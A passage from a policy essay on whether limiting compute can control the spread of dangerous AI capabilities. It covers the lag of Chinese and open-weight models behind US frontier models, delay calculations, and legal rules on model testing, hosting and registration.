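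In a joint report with the select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes how people adapt downloaded models, rename them and build them into other products, where their origin is hard to trace. The committees also mention break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If so, American limits on DeepSeek's access to chips did not stop the attacker from using its model.

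Compute still limits how widely someone can use an open model. One attack may cost a few dollars, but running thousands of copies around the clock takes a data centre, whose owner could notice and shut them off. Control of compute therefore protects against very large operations much better than against a single criminal.

### Leaders, followers and time

People who say compute control doesn't work may mean that it can't stop the leading developers, that it can't stop the developers behind them, or that it only delays developers.

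There is little evidence for the claim about leaders. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its capability index since 2023 came from the United States, where developers have by far the most compute. That fits the view that export controls keep Chinese developers from taking the lead, although American companies were already ahead before the controls began. The finding doesn't show whether a government could hold back an American leader by limiting its chips, because no government has tried.

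The claim about followers is much better supported. Over the same period, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of four to seven months this summer, down from six to ten in 2025. The House committees report that Z.ai's newest model can build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

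Compute control therefore mostly delays developers. Suppose every developer's compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency improves tenfold, so that effective compute grows fiftyfold. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach the leader's present level in about seven months (0.59 years), because 50 to the power of 0.59 is about 10. That matches the average Chinese lag, but both growth rates are too uncertain for the match to be strong evidence. Cutting the follower to a hundredth of the leader's compute would only double the delay, to about 14 months.

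Stopping a follower's compute from growing would have more effect. At the same rate of efficiency improvement, the follower would need a year to match today's leading model. It would need about 20 months after release to match a model that the leader released a year from now, and the delay would keep lengthening. This calculation ignores distillation and open weights, which would both shorten the delay.

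A seven-month delay helps only if people use it to prepare. Software companies could use the leading model to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals get an equivalent model. A government could vaccinate people or secure laboratories, but seven months is a short time for either. A delay helps much less against a danger that has no defence, because the capability will still arrive.

Legal rules could cover several things that limits on compute miss. A legislature could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, however little compute they used. It could also make companies that host or sell AI services record which model they are running, and penalise companies that use false identities to get access to a rival's model. The European Commission can already impose extra duties on the developer of a capable model that falls below its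 compute threshold.

Such rules would work best against companies with offices, customers and money in the country that makes them. An American law could stop a cloud company in Virginia from hosting Z.ai's next model, but it could not stop Z.ai from publishing the weights in Beijing. Someone who runs those weights at home would probably break no AI law. The police could act only after that person had used the model to commit a crime, and only if they could identify them.
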